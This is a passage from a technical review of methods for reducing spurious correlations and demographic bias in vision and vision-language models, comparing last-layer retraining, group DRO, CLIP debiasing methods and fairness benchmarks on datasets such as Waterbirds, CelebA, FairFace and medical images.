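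In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that the retrained networks were still susceptible to shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the smallest group changed.

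Some researchers had reported gains from retraining the last layer even on data as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by controlling the group balance of the data in both training and retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set used for it was better balanced than the training set. They conclude that methods that appear to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly.

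One of these methods, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out image in proportion to $e^{-\gamma\hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct answer. It also balances the classes. With $\gamma=4$, an image for which this probability was 10% counts 30 times as much as one for which it was 95%. If most of the low-probability images are exceptions to the shortcut, this weighting comes close to balancing the groups.

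### The methods compared

Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training, Just Train Twice, group DRO, last-layer retraining and simple ways of balancing the data under one protocol. They tried 16 random settings per method and ran the best setting three times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In the columns without group labels, the methods that need groups balance the classes (for example, blond and not blond) instead.

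| Method | Waterbirds, no group labels | Waterbirds, with group labels | CelebA, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 69.1 | 57.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2 | 72.0 | 48.3 |
| Balanced sampling | 70.0 | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting | 71.9 | 86.9 | 69.6 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 78.6 | 68.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0 | 91.0 | 73.7 |

Yang and colleagues tested several methods on CelebA with group labels. Ordinary training scored 62.6%, Just Train Twice 70.0%, balanced sampling 87.4% and group DRO 89.0%. These figures are optimistic because they chose the settings that did best on the test images. Kirichenko and colleagues report 88.3% for last-layer retraining in their own tests.

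Last-layer retraining without group labels performs very well on Waterbirds, probably in part because the method normally fits the new layer on validation images, which in this dataset are better balanced than the training images. A similar method that fits the last layer on class-balanced training images scored only 76.3%. On CelebA, last-layer retraining without group labels did no better than balanced sampling.

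Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether the complicated methods are needed. Their simplest alternative discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest. This leaves 224 training images for Waterbirds and 5,548 for CelebA, about 3% of the original. It reached worst-group accuracies of 89.1% and 85.6%, compared with 87.1% and 86.9% for group DRO. These accuracy differences could be due to chance, but the simpler method trained seven times faster. Group DRO was clearly better, by more than 8 points, on a text task in which the shortcut applied to only a small part of the data.

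Discarding images also relies less on regularisation. Removing it lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points for the discarding method, but by 10 for group DRO and 12 for reweighting. However, if 224 images are enough to do well on Waterbirds, the test may be too easy to show what the other methods could add.

Results often differ more between studies than between methods. With ordinary training, ResNet-50 scored 60.0% on Waterbirds in the first experiment by Sagawa and colleagues and 85.5% in the one by Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned it heavily and picked the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. A new method can look impressive next to a badly tuned baseline. In *VB-Mitigator*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) also criticize inconsistent evaluation and offer common code for 12 methods and seven datasets.

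### Newer encoders and newer benchmarks

Starting from a better-known encoder does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B on Waterbirds from several sets of pretrained weights, using group labels to choose the settings.

| Starting weights | Ordinary training (%) | Just Train Twice (%) | Last-layer retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 40.4 | 40.4 | 78.2 |
| DINO, self-supervised on ImageNet | 63.9 | 64.6 | 90.2 |
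| SWAG, trained on Instagram hashtags | 82.7 | 81.2 | 87.5 |

The choice of encoder changed the result of ordinary training by 42 points, more than most corrections do. CLIP may do badly here because captions often describe the whole scene, so its embeddings contain a lot about the background. A CLIP model also has the problem before anyone trains a classifier on it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 47.2% on Waterbirds for a ConvNeXt version.

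Correcting only the last layer still helps in recent tests. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares methods that use the same extracted features on Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% for ordinary training, depending on the setting, and the averages for robust methods ranged from 63% to 95%. The main analysis excludes 33 of 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy fell below a set minimum, so developers can expect some failures.

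*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) adds a low-compute step before retraining. It rescales and mixes the features so that they have equal spread and are uncorrelated. This improved average accuracy over the groups on Waterbirds, but two of the methods lost up to 0.8 points on CelebA.

Results from the broadest recent benchmark are less encouraging. Tan and colleagues tuned each method separately on seven datasets, six of which show people or their skin, and checked whether it beat well-tuned ordinary training for both groups at once. On the test images, group DRO succeeded on one dataset, last-layer retraining on two, adversarial training on three and the GapReg penalty on none. RandAugment, a standard technique that randomly distorts the training images and uses no group labels, succeeded on all seven.

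In Tan and colleagues' results, the worse-served group did at least as well as before on all seven datasets, but its improvements were small, from nothing to about 2 points. The gap in accuracy or AUC grew on five of the seven because the other group gained more. Their table therefore only partly supports their claim of a consistent gain in parity.

Their groups were whole populations, such as men and women, which partly explains why group DRO looks weaker here than in the earlier studies. A network can misclassify nearly all blond men and still be accurate for men overall. But the contrast between datasets remains when the measure takes the label into account. Last-layer retraining raised an equalised-odds score from 66.5 to 97.8 out of 100 on Waterbirds, while the score for wavy hair on CelebA stayed at 82. Tan and colleagues reasonably warn against judging fairness methods on a dataset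 of birds.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Methods that train without group labels usually still need them to choose the settings and when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose models by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method, including 20 points for Just Train Twice.

Yang and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy, the model's accuracy on the label it classifies worst, was a better substitute. Models chosen this way scored an average of 2.4 points lower than the best possible choice over the 12 datasets, while those chosen by overall accuracy scored 10.2 points lower. On CelebA, the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

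Worst-class accuracy works on CelebA because blond people are the rarer class, and models that identify more of them tend to identify more of the blond men too. But it is a coarse guide, because women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set. On data with the same proportions, a model could miss every blond man and still classify 94% of blond people correctly.

Choosing by worst-group accuracy can make a model's positive answers less reliable. In the CelebA tests with group labels, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but the share of "blond" answers that were right fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. In a medical product, the equivalent would be fewer missed cases in the worst group but many more false alarms.

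### Which method to try

A developer who has group labels for the whole training set and can retrain the encoder should first train on equal numbers of images from each group, which is quick and needs little tuning. If this discards too many images, group DRO is worth trying next. Near-perfect training accuracy on the smallest group, with much lower accuracy on held-out images, is a sign of memorisation. In that case, training should stop earlier or use a stronger regularisation penalty.

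With a frozen encoder, or with group labels for only a few hundred images, last-layer retraining is the obvious choice. The developer should keep some of the labelled images out of the retraining. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, last-layer retraining improved results for both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two test sets, probably because the new layer had been fitted to validation images. If a balanced last layer still does badly for a group, the encoder may not have captured the features the task requires. Another encoder, or more pictures of that group, would then be more useful than another way of weighting the same features.

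A developer without group labels can easily try Just Train Twice or automatic feature reweighting, and use worst-class accuracy to choose between versions. Someone should look through the images that the method gives more weight, since they may be mislabelled. The developer will still need group labels for a test set.

Fairness penalties and adversarial training suit narrower aims. A penalty is useful when a product must meet a specific requirement, such as equal false positive rates. The developer should then check each group's accuracy, in case the penalty has made the groups more equal only by making results worse for some of them. Adversarial training is the only one of these methods that aims to remove information about group membership from the embedding, which matters for search and matching.

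## Reducing bias in a model that is already trained

Most developers download an encoder instead of training one. They cannot change its training images, and fine-tuning it on balanced data may cost too much or damage features that other products need. They can still change the embeddings before a product uses them. Setting a separate threshold for each group would leave the embeddings unchanged.

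### Projection

The simplest correction removes one direction from every embedding. The developer finds a direction $v$ that separates two groups, for example by subtracting the average embedding of men's pictures from the average for women's, and scales it to length 1. Each embedding $z$ then becomes:

$$z'=z-(v\cdot z)\,v$$

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first is 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men, and the second is 0.8 for people with long hair and −0.8 for people with short hair. A long-haired woman has $z=(0.6,0.8)$, and the direction for sex is $v=(1,0)$. Then $v\cdot z=0.6$, and subtracting the part of $z$ along $v$ gives $z'=(0.6,0.8)-0.6\,(1,0)=(0,0.8)$. Dividing by the new length, 0.8, gives (0, 1). A long-haired man gets the same embedding.

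With the number for sex removed, a probe can still use hair length to predict sex. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 90% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair. A probe that classifies everyone with long hair (a positive second number) as a woman, and everyone else as a man, will be right 90% of the time.

### Correcting the text side of CLIP

CLIP's text encoder lets a developer describe a group in words instead of collecting pictures. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, put the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" into the columns of a matrix $A$ and removed them all at once:

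$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

They multiplied only the text embeddings by $P_0$, which requires no images, labels or training. But a handful of phrases describes a group imprecisely, and the projection also removes what the phrases have in common, such as the idea of a person.

Chuang and colleagues therefore calibrated the projection with pairs of phrases that should mean the same once gender has gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". With $n$ pairs, and $d_k$ as the difference between the two embeddings in pair $k$, the full correction is:

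$$P=P_0\Bigl(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}d_k\,d_k^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The new factor shrinks embeddings along the directions in which the pairs differ. With a single pair whose difference is $d_1$, it divides the part of an embedding along $d_1$ by $1+\lambda\lVert d_1\rVert^2$. At the paper's setting of $\lambda=1000$, the divisor is 251 for a difference of length 0.5 and only 1.1 for a difference of length 0.01.

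Calibrating the projection greatly improved worst-group accuracy in zero-shot classification. In a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 39.6% without correction, 48.1% with projection alone and 74.0% with calibrated projection. On CelebA's blond-hair task, projection alone lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 61.4%, while calibrated projection raised it to 82.2%.

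In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) learned a correction instead of calculating one. They added two adjustable vectors to the start of every text query, where the vectors act like extra words, and left CLIP unchanged. They used an adversarial classifier to predict a person's gender from how similar their FairFace photograph was to ten phrases such as "a photo of a smart person". They trained the vectors to make the classifier fail, and used a second loss to keep pictures matched with their captions.

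This method needs labelled faces, but it takes only about three hours on one graphics processor. Gender MaxSkew, which measures how over-represented the most favoured group is in search results, fell from 0.233 to 0.113. This means the more common sex went from roughly 63% of the top 1,000 pictures to 56%. The share of searches that found the right picture in the top five rose from 85.9% to 88.5%, probably because the second loss used pictures from the same collection. Without that loss, MaxSkew fell to 0.073, but only 64.2% of searches succeeded. Any method can reduce skew by making a model worse at searching, because random results from a balanced collection have almost no skew.

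### Correcting images and text together

Correcting only the text embeddings can weaken the match between pictures and captions. In the two-number example, a picture of a long-haired woman and its caption might both have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 1. Projecting only the caption's embedding changes it to (0, 1) and lowers the similarity to 0.8, while projecting both embeddings keeps the similarity at 1.

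Removing the same direction from both image and text embeddings may not work in a real model. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, found that CLIP's image embeddings had a significant association between gender and careers, while the main associations in its text embeddings concerned race and gender in science. They trained a module that estimates the group-related part of each embedding, aligns those parts between a picture and its caption, and then subtracts them. The training also pulls the "male" and "female" versions of a text together and keeps CLIP's original matching loss.

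Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, learn one function for image embeddings and another for text embeddings. They choose the functions to maximise:

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,S)+\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,S)+\tau_z\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T)$$

Here $Z_I$ and $Z_T$ are the corrected image and text embeddings, $Y$ is the label to predict, and $S$ is now the group. $\mathrm{Dep}$ measures statistical dependence, including nonlinear relationships that a projection misses, and is zero when two variables are independent. The $\tau$ values set how much each term counts, and the last term keeps images matched with text. When one function is fixed, a formula gives the best version of the other, so the method alternates between them. Training took 32 seconds on Waterbirds.

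FairerCLIP can also learn without labels by starting from CLIP's own predictions of $Y$ and the group $S$. It updates the predictions of $Y$ after each round but keeps the original predictions of $S$, because the corrected embeddings contain less and less information about the group. The researchers still used group labels on validation images to choose the settings.

| Worst-group accuracy without training labels (%) | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
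|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, uncorrected | 39.6 | 45.3 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
| Calibrated projection | 74.0 | 68.8 | 82.2 | 76.1 |
| FairerCLIP | 74.8 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 86.1 |

Dehdashtian and colleagues also tried a harder task, detecting high cheekbones, which are more common in one sex in CelebA. An ordinary probe on ViT-L/14 had true positive rates that differed by 14 points between men and women. FairerCLIP reduced the gap to 0.005 points and lowered accuracy only from 84.8% to 83.8%. A gap that small is partly luck, because in a group of 5,000 people one changed prediction moves the rate by 0.02 points.

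### A separate correction for each query

FairerCLIP has to train again when a user adds a new label, which makes it awkward for a search engine, whose queries aren't known in advance. *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates a new correction for every query. For "a photo of a nurse", a language model writes versions that say "male nurse" and "female nurse". The differences between their embeddings and the original's show how gender is represented for nurses in particular, and the method projects those directions out.

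The result may still be closer to pictures of one sex. BendVLM therefore looks through a reference collection with group labels and finds the 100 pictures of each sex that best match the query. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average embeddings of the two sets, the corrected query is proportional to:

$$z'-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)\cdot z'}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

This is a rearrangement of the paper's own formula for two groups. It is another projection, but the direction now comes from pictures relevant to the query. After the projection, the query has the same average similarity to both sets.

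In searches of FairFace for stereotype words such as "terrorist", BendVLM reduced gender MaxSkew in CLIP ViT-B/16 from 0.338 to 0.080 and racial MaxSkew from 0.808 to 0.553. Plain and calibrated projection raised gender MaxSkew to 0.520 and 0.606. BendVLM had somewhat of an advantage in this test, because its reference pictures came from the same dataset as the pictures being searched. Gerych and colleagues also picked 20 photographs for which a captioning model had written harmful captions. After correction, 6 captions were less harmful, 3 were more harmful and 11 were about the same. If the correction had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about half the time.

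### Queries that mention a group

Someone who searches for "a mother with her baby" wants pictures of women, but a model that ignores gender would also return fathers. In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar failure in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP's text embeddings. After projection removed gender from those embeddings, the generator drew men for the prompt "a female doctor". Some queries imply a group without naming it. Berg and colleagues give the example of a search for a 19th-century dockworker, where mostly male results would be accurate.

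Gerych and colleagues suggest using a language model or a word list to detect queries that name a group, and skipping the correction for those queries. A short list containing "woman" and "female" would miss "mother", "nun" and "bride", so the language model seems the safer choice.

SANER trains a model to treat gender-neutral captions differently from captions that specify gender. It takes a caption such as "A woman is eating salad", replaces "woman" with "person", and also writes male and female versions. A small extra layer learns to make the neutral caption equally similar to both versions, while another loss keeps the original caption's embedding close to what it was. SANER needs word lists but no group labels, so it can train on any captioned photographs. On FairFace, it reduced gender MaxSkew for occupations from 0.337 to 0.145, whereas projection raised it to 0.374.

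### Switching off attention heads

All these methods correct the encoder's output. Two studies from 2026 instead look for the parts inside the encoder that carry information about groups, and switch those parts off.

The first study relies on how a vision transformer builds an embedding. In each layer, several components called attention heads gather information from different patches of the picture. Each head adds a list of numbers to a running total, as do other components. Because the final embedding is essentially this total, researchers can calculate what any one head contributed and compare that with the text embedding of a word such as "woman".

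Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked for demographic bias in the 384 attention heads of a ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION's 2 billion image-text pairs. They averaged each head's contribution over the pictures of an occupation and compared the average with text embeddings for the occupation and for demographic groups. They suspected a head of bias if its contribution pointed much more clearly to one demographic group than to the others. To switch a head off, they replaced its contribution with its average over all the pictures, so that it was the same whether a picture showed a man or a woman.

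The test used 25,416 FACET photographs of people in 42 occupations. The researchers measured bias with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no dependence) to 1 and measures how strongly the predicted occupation depends on a person's group among people with the same actual job. As a control, they switched off random heads from the same layers ten times.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy (%) | Cramér's V |
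|---|---|---|
| None, gender test | 64.30 | 0.381 |
| Four suspected gender heads | 64.72 | 0.362 |
| Four random heads, average | 64.16 | 0.381 |
| None, age test | 64.30 | 0.224 |
| Three suspected age heads | 64.50 | 0.222 |
| Three random heads, average | 63.87 | 0.226 |

Switching off the four heads reduced overall gender bias by only 5%, but some occupations changed much more. CLIP had labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and only 13.4% as doctors. With the heads off, it labelled 55.3% as nurses and 29.6% as doctors, while the share of male doctors it recognised hardly changed. A single head in the last layer accounted for most of this improvement. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the model had also relied on gender to recognise them. Yasser and colleagues therefore treat switching heads off as a way to diagnose bias, not as a finished correction.

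The gender result is probably a little optimistic because the researchers used the same photographs to pick the best of 2,400 combinations of thresholds for flagging suspect heads and to measure the final result. But Cramér's V fell by 0.019, more than nine times the standard deviation across the random sets, so the choice of thresholds is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

Age bias was much harder to locate. CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones, and switching off the three suspected age heads did not change the figure for older guards. There were only 29 older guards, but switching off the heads also had a tiny effect across all occupations. Yasser and colleagues suggest that age bias is spread over many parts of the network, but acknowledge that their text phrases may have failed to find the right heads.

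### Switching off units in a sparse autoencoder

A single number in an embedding usually reflects many things at once, so setting it to zero would remove more than gender. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list in which most entries are zero for any one picture. In its basic form, it turns an embedding $x$ into a list $h$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

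$$h=\sigma\bigl(W_1(x-b_1)\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_2h+b_2$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ to minimise $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k|h_k|$, which favours an accurate rebuilt embedding and a list with few nonzero entries. Because only a few entries, or units, are active at once, each tends to represent something recognisable, such as a beard or an elderly face.

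In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) attached such a network to CLIP's last layer, with eight units for each number in that layer. They trained it without group labels, then used labels to find units that were active for at least 90% of one group but not of any other. For each group, they set the unit with the highest average activity to zero and rebuilt the embedding. The final embedding is 60% rebuilt and 40% original, so even a perfect correction would leave 40% of what it was meant to remove.

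The table gives An and colleagues' comparison of the methods, measured by gender MaxSkew in searches of FairFace with CLIP ViT-B/16. They reran some of the methods and copied the figures for others from earlier papers.

| Correction | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 | 0.325 |
| Learned prompts | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.193 | 0.287 |
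| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| BendVLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 | – |
| Autoencoder on images | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| Autoencoder on text | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |
| Autoencoder on both | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.180 | 0.103 |

The text version did well here, although the image version was better in a larger CLIP model. At the usual 60% setting, accuracy on ten easy object classes fell from 99.1% to 98.5% with the text version and from 99.5% to 97.5% with the image version. With fully rebuilt embeddings, accuracy fell to 87.8% with the text version and 59.1% with the image version.

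In the image version, switching off the gender units gave a gender MaxSkew of 0.139, barely better than the 0.141 from switching off random units as a control. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from passing the embeddings through the autoencoder rather than from switching off the gender units, probably because rebuilding the embeddings loses detail and makes the rankings more random. The units for other attributes had a clearer effect. Switching off the age units gave an age MaxSkew of 0.832, compared with 0.958 for random units, and switching off the race units gave a racial MaxSkew of 0.558, compared with 0.610 for random units.

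The age result may be compatible with the finding that age bias is spread over many attention heads, although the two seem to conflict. The autoencoder takes its input from the last layer, where the contributions of all the heads have been added together. Many heads could each contribute a little to one direction for age, and the autoencoder could find that direction even though no single head matters much. The studies also used different CLIP models and measures, so this explanation still needs to be tested on one model.

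An and colleagues also applied the method to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The model's rate of "yes" answers had differed significantly between men and women on 62% of questions, and the method reduced that to 50% without lowering the model's score on a general test.

### Recovering what a correction removed

Critics of projection point out that removing a direction does not remove the information. For this reason, Berg and colleagues decided against correcting embeddings directly. They cited a 2019 study by Gonen and Goldberg, which found that gender bias remained in the distances between supposedly neutral words.

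A probe can miss information that is still in the embeddings. In the two-number example, suppose the developer projects out the direction between the groups' average embeddings, which are (0.6, 0.64) for women and (−0.6, −0.64) for men. The averages become identical, and the best weights for a logistic regression probe trained on the unscaled results are zero, so the probe learns nothing. But every embedding now lies on a line, with long-haired women at 0.11, long-haired men at 0.98, short-haired men at −0.11 and short-haired women at −0.98. A decision tree could identify everyone's sex from those positions. An auditor checking whether information has been removed should therefore try several kinds of probe, including flexible ones.

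How much this matters depends on the product. A search engine that ranks pictures by cosine similarity never trains a probe, so a correction can make its results fairer even if the embeddings still reveal people's sex. A hospital that trains its own probe on the image embeddings could bring the bias back without noticing. Learned prompts, calibrated projection, BendVLM and SANER would not help the hospital, because they change only the text embeddings. Developers should not promise that embeddings are anonymous just because a projection has removed one direction.

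### Side effects on other groups

Correcting one bias can make another worse. When Gerych and colleagues removed gender from queries about hair colour, racial MaxSkew in the results rose from 0.606 to 0.826 with plain projection and to 0.837 with BendVLM. (The table's headings for MaxSkew and KL divergence appear to be swapped, since KL divergence can never be larger than MaxSkew.) Using only BendVLM's step based on reference pictures left MaxSkew at 0.594, so the projection based on words seems to be the cause. This may be because removing gender gives the rest of the query, including anything related to race, more influence on the ranking.

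Switching off parts of the model has similar effects. The attention head most responsible for misclassifying female doctors as nurses also carries information about age, and removing it slightly increased age bias among guards. In the autoencoder study, racial MaxSkew was 0.630 after removing the age units at full strength, compared with 0.576 after removing random units.

Berg and colleagues found the opposite. Training a model to hide gender also reduced racial MaxSkew by 40%. However, this figure appears to come from the version trained without the matching loss, which had become much worse at search, so its results may have been more random rather than less biased. The practical answer is to measure bias for every group the product serves after each correction, including groups the correction did not target.

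### From face photographs to ordinary pictures

Most of these tests involve searching collections of cropped faces, and many of the corrections were trained on such faces too. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Their learned prompts reduced gender MaxSkew by 69% on FairFace but by 37% on UTKFace, another face collection. On UTKFace, NDKL, which also takes the order of the results into account, rose by 17%. UTKFace had little skew to begin with, so its percentages describe small changes.

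SANER gives better evidence that the gains can carry over. On PATA, whose pictures show people in scenes, it reduced gender MaxSkew for occupations from 0.187 to 0.095. Plain projection, which had worsened the occupation results on FairFace, reduced it to 0.136 on PATA.

Cropped faces also make the problem artificially simple. Nothing in a close-up shows whether someone is a doctor, so a fair model can only rank the faces without regard to group. An ordinary photograph may show a stethoscope or a uniform, and a good correction has to keep that evidence while removing the stereotype. FACET's photographs contain such clues. By checking predictions against people's real occupations, Yasser and colleagues found that improving the model's results for female doctors had made it worse at recognising nurses, which a search of cropped faces could not have revealed.

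## Checking that a correction works on new data

A correction that closes a gap on the developer's own test images can still fail. The gap may have closed only because the better-served group now gets worse results, or it may reopen in another hospital. Before releasing a corrected model, the developer should write down what counts as success, such as missing no more than 10% of cases in any group, and then run an acceptance test:

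1. Train an uncorrected model on the same data, with as much tuning, as a baseline.
2. Train both models from several random starts, because gaps can change from run to run.
3. Report every group's error rate for both models, as well as the gap.
4. Measure groups that the correction did not target, since removing one bias can worsen another.
5. Test on images from another place, without retraining.
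6. Keep measuring after release.

### The uncorrected model as a baseline

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, trained over 7,000 models to test whether ten corrections, including resampling, group DRO and adversarial training, beat ordinary training on medical images. They used ten datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

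No method was significantly better than ordinary training in overall AUC, the worst-served group's AUC or the gap between groups, either on the original collections or on data from elsewhere. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many points in training and uses no group labels, ranked best for overall and worst-group AUC.

The benchmark could easily miss a modest but real improvement, so this result doesn't prove that corrections do nothing. The benchmark compares average ranks, and with 11 methods and about 20 combinations of collection and attribute, the average ranks of two methods must differ by more than three places to count as significantly different.

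The rule for choosing among trained versions of a model made a clearer difference. Zong and colleagues compared three such rules under ordinary training. Choosing by the worst-served group's AUC gave that group a better average rank (about 1.5) than choosing by overall AUC did (about 2.5), with no significant loss in overall AUC. A developer who tunes the correction for the worst-served group and the baseline for overall accuracy will therefore credit the correction with a gain that came from the choice of version.

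*FairMedFM* (2024) extends this kind of comparison to medical foundation models, which are large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks. Tan and colleagues (2026) also found that few corrections reliably beat a well-tuned baseline, in a benchmark that mostly used pictures of people.

### Levelling down

Suppose a screening model misses 5% of cases in group A and 15% in group B, and a "corrected" model misses 15% in both. With 1,000 ill patients in each group, the correction closes the 10-point gap by raising the number of missed cases from 200 to 300, without lowering the miss rate in group B. A report that gives only the gap would make this look like a complete success.

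In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing corrections on CelebA. Averaged over 13 labels, the corrections lowered accuracy for both men and women, and the accuracy gap shrank because the sex that started with higher accuracy lost more.

Their explanation starts by splitting each group's error into three parts. $N$ is error from inconsistent labels, $B$ is error that remains because the model is too simple to fit the data, and $V$ is the extra error on new images that comes from learning on a limited sample. The expected gap is:

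$$\bigl|(N_A+B_A+V_A)-(N_B+B_B+V_B)\bigr|$$

Simple models make many errors even on their training data, so a penalty calculated on that data can move errors from one group to the other. A large image network labels nearly every training image correctly, which leaves $N$ and $B$ close to zero and the gap close to $|V_A-V_B|$. The penalty then has almost nothing to correct. It can still disrupt training, which shrinks the gap because a model that guesses at random treats all groups equally.

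Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging a correction by accuracy on the worst-served group. Their own method adds artificial faces made by blending real ones in an image generator. With 10,000 training images, it raised accuracy for the worse-served sex from 85.7% to 85.9%, while the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer looking only at the gap would have rejected the method. In another test, ordinary random distortion of the training images helped more than artificial faces did. Worst-group accuracy was 89.2% with neither technique, 89.6% with artificial faces, 90.2% with random distortion and 90.3% with both.

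Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to levelling down on moral and legal grounds, focusing on cases where one group's loss does nothing to help the other. In medicine, this harms patients just to equalise a metric, and they argue that it also shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected. They propose minimum rates instead. If a model must find at least 90% of cases in every group, the developer has to raise group B's rate from 85% but has no reason to lower group A's from 95%.

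A minimum rate can still leave groups unequal, which matters more when they compete for something scarce. Zong and colleagues suggest giving weight to the gap between groups when a hospital allocates intensive care beds, and to the worst-served group's results in diagnosis. That seems right, since missing one patient's cancer does not help diagnose another's.

### When fairness costs accuracy

Suppose a developer has three models. The first has error rates of 5% for group A and 15% for group B, the second 7% and 11%, and the third 12% and 12%. Choosing between the first two is a trade-off, because the second lowers group B's error rate by 4 points but raises group A's by 2. The third is the most equal but is worse for both groups than the second, so its extra errors reflect a poor method. To tell a trade-off from a poor method, the developer should plot both groups' error rates for every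 version, including the uncorrected ones.

Whether improving the worst group's accuracy lowers overall accuracy can depend on how the groups are defined. When Zietlow and colleagues compared men with women, adding artificial faces slightly improved accuracy for both. They then split each sex by the correct answer, into four groups, and made more artificial faces for whichever group was doing worst. With the full training set, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

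Some trade-offs are unavoidable. For example, equal error rates conflict with calibrated scores when groups have different base rates. Other trade-offs disappear when the developer adds data or improves training, so lower accuracy under one method is weak evidence that fairness itself requires a loss of accuracy.

### Three corrections for gaze estimation

*Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan, 2026) tested three common corrections on software that estimates where a person is looking, which cars can use to monitor drivers. The corrections were reweighting, oversampling (copying images from smaller groups) and resampling (drawing those images more often). A classifier assigned the race labels, and a person then checked them.

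The researchers trained five models on the Gaze360 dataset. The table gives their average errors in degrees on its test images, first for white people and then for Black people.

| Model | Uncorrected | Oversampling | Resampling | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8 / 10.7 | 10.0 / 11.5 | 10.1 / 11.3 | 9.9 / 10.7 |
| MCGaze | 10.3 / 11.7 | 10.1 / 12.3 | 10.1 / 11.4 | 18.5 / 16.8 |
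| L2CS-Net | 10.4 / 11.8 | 10.4 / 11.6 | 10.6 / 11.6 | 10.6 / 11.6 |
| PureGaze | 10.7 / 12.3 | 10.7 / 11.8 | 11.0 / 11.7 | 10.8 / 12.0 |
| GazeTR | 10.2 / 11.7 | 10.3 / 11.7 | 10.2 / 11.6 | 10.1 / 11.8 |

No correction helped every model. For L2CS-Net, resampling narrowed the gap by 0.3 degrees, but about two thirds of that reduction came from errors increasing for white people.

The reweighted MCGaze shows how a failed model can pass a fairness test. Its average error rose from 11.3 to 18.3 degrees for Asian people and from 10.3 to 18.5 degrees for white people. The two averages no longer differed significantly, so the model counted as fair for that pair of groups.

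The researchers also tested the models on a second collection, GazeCapture. Without a correction, CrossGaze's gap between Black and white people was 4.4 degrees on GazeCapture, compared with 0.8 on Gaze360. The benefits of correction mostly disappeared on the new data. Across all the models, pairs of groups and fairness measures in the study's tables, resampling improved 48 of 80 results on Gaze360 and worsened 23, while on GazeCapture it improved 29 and worsened 35.

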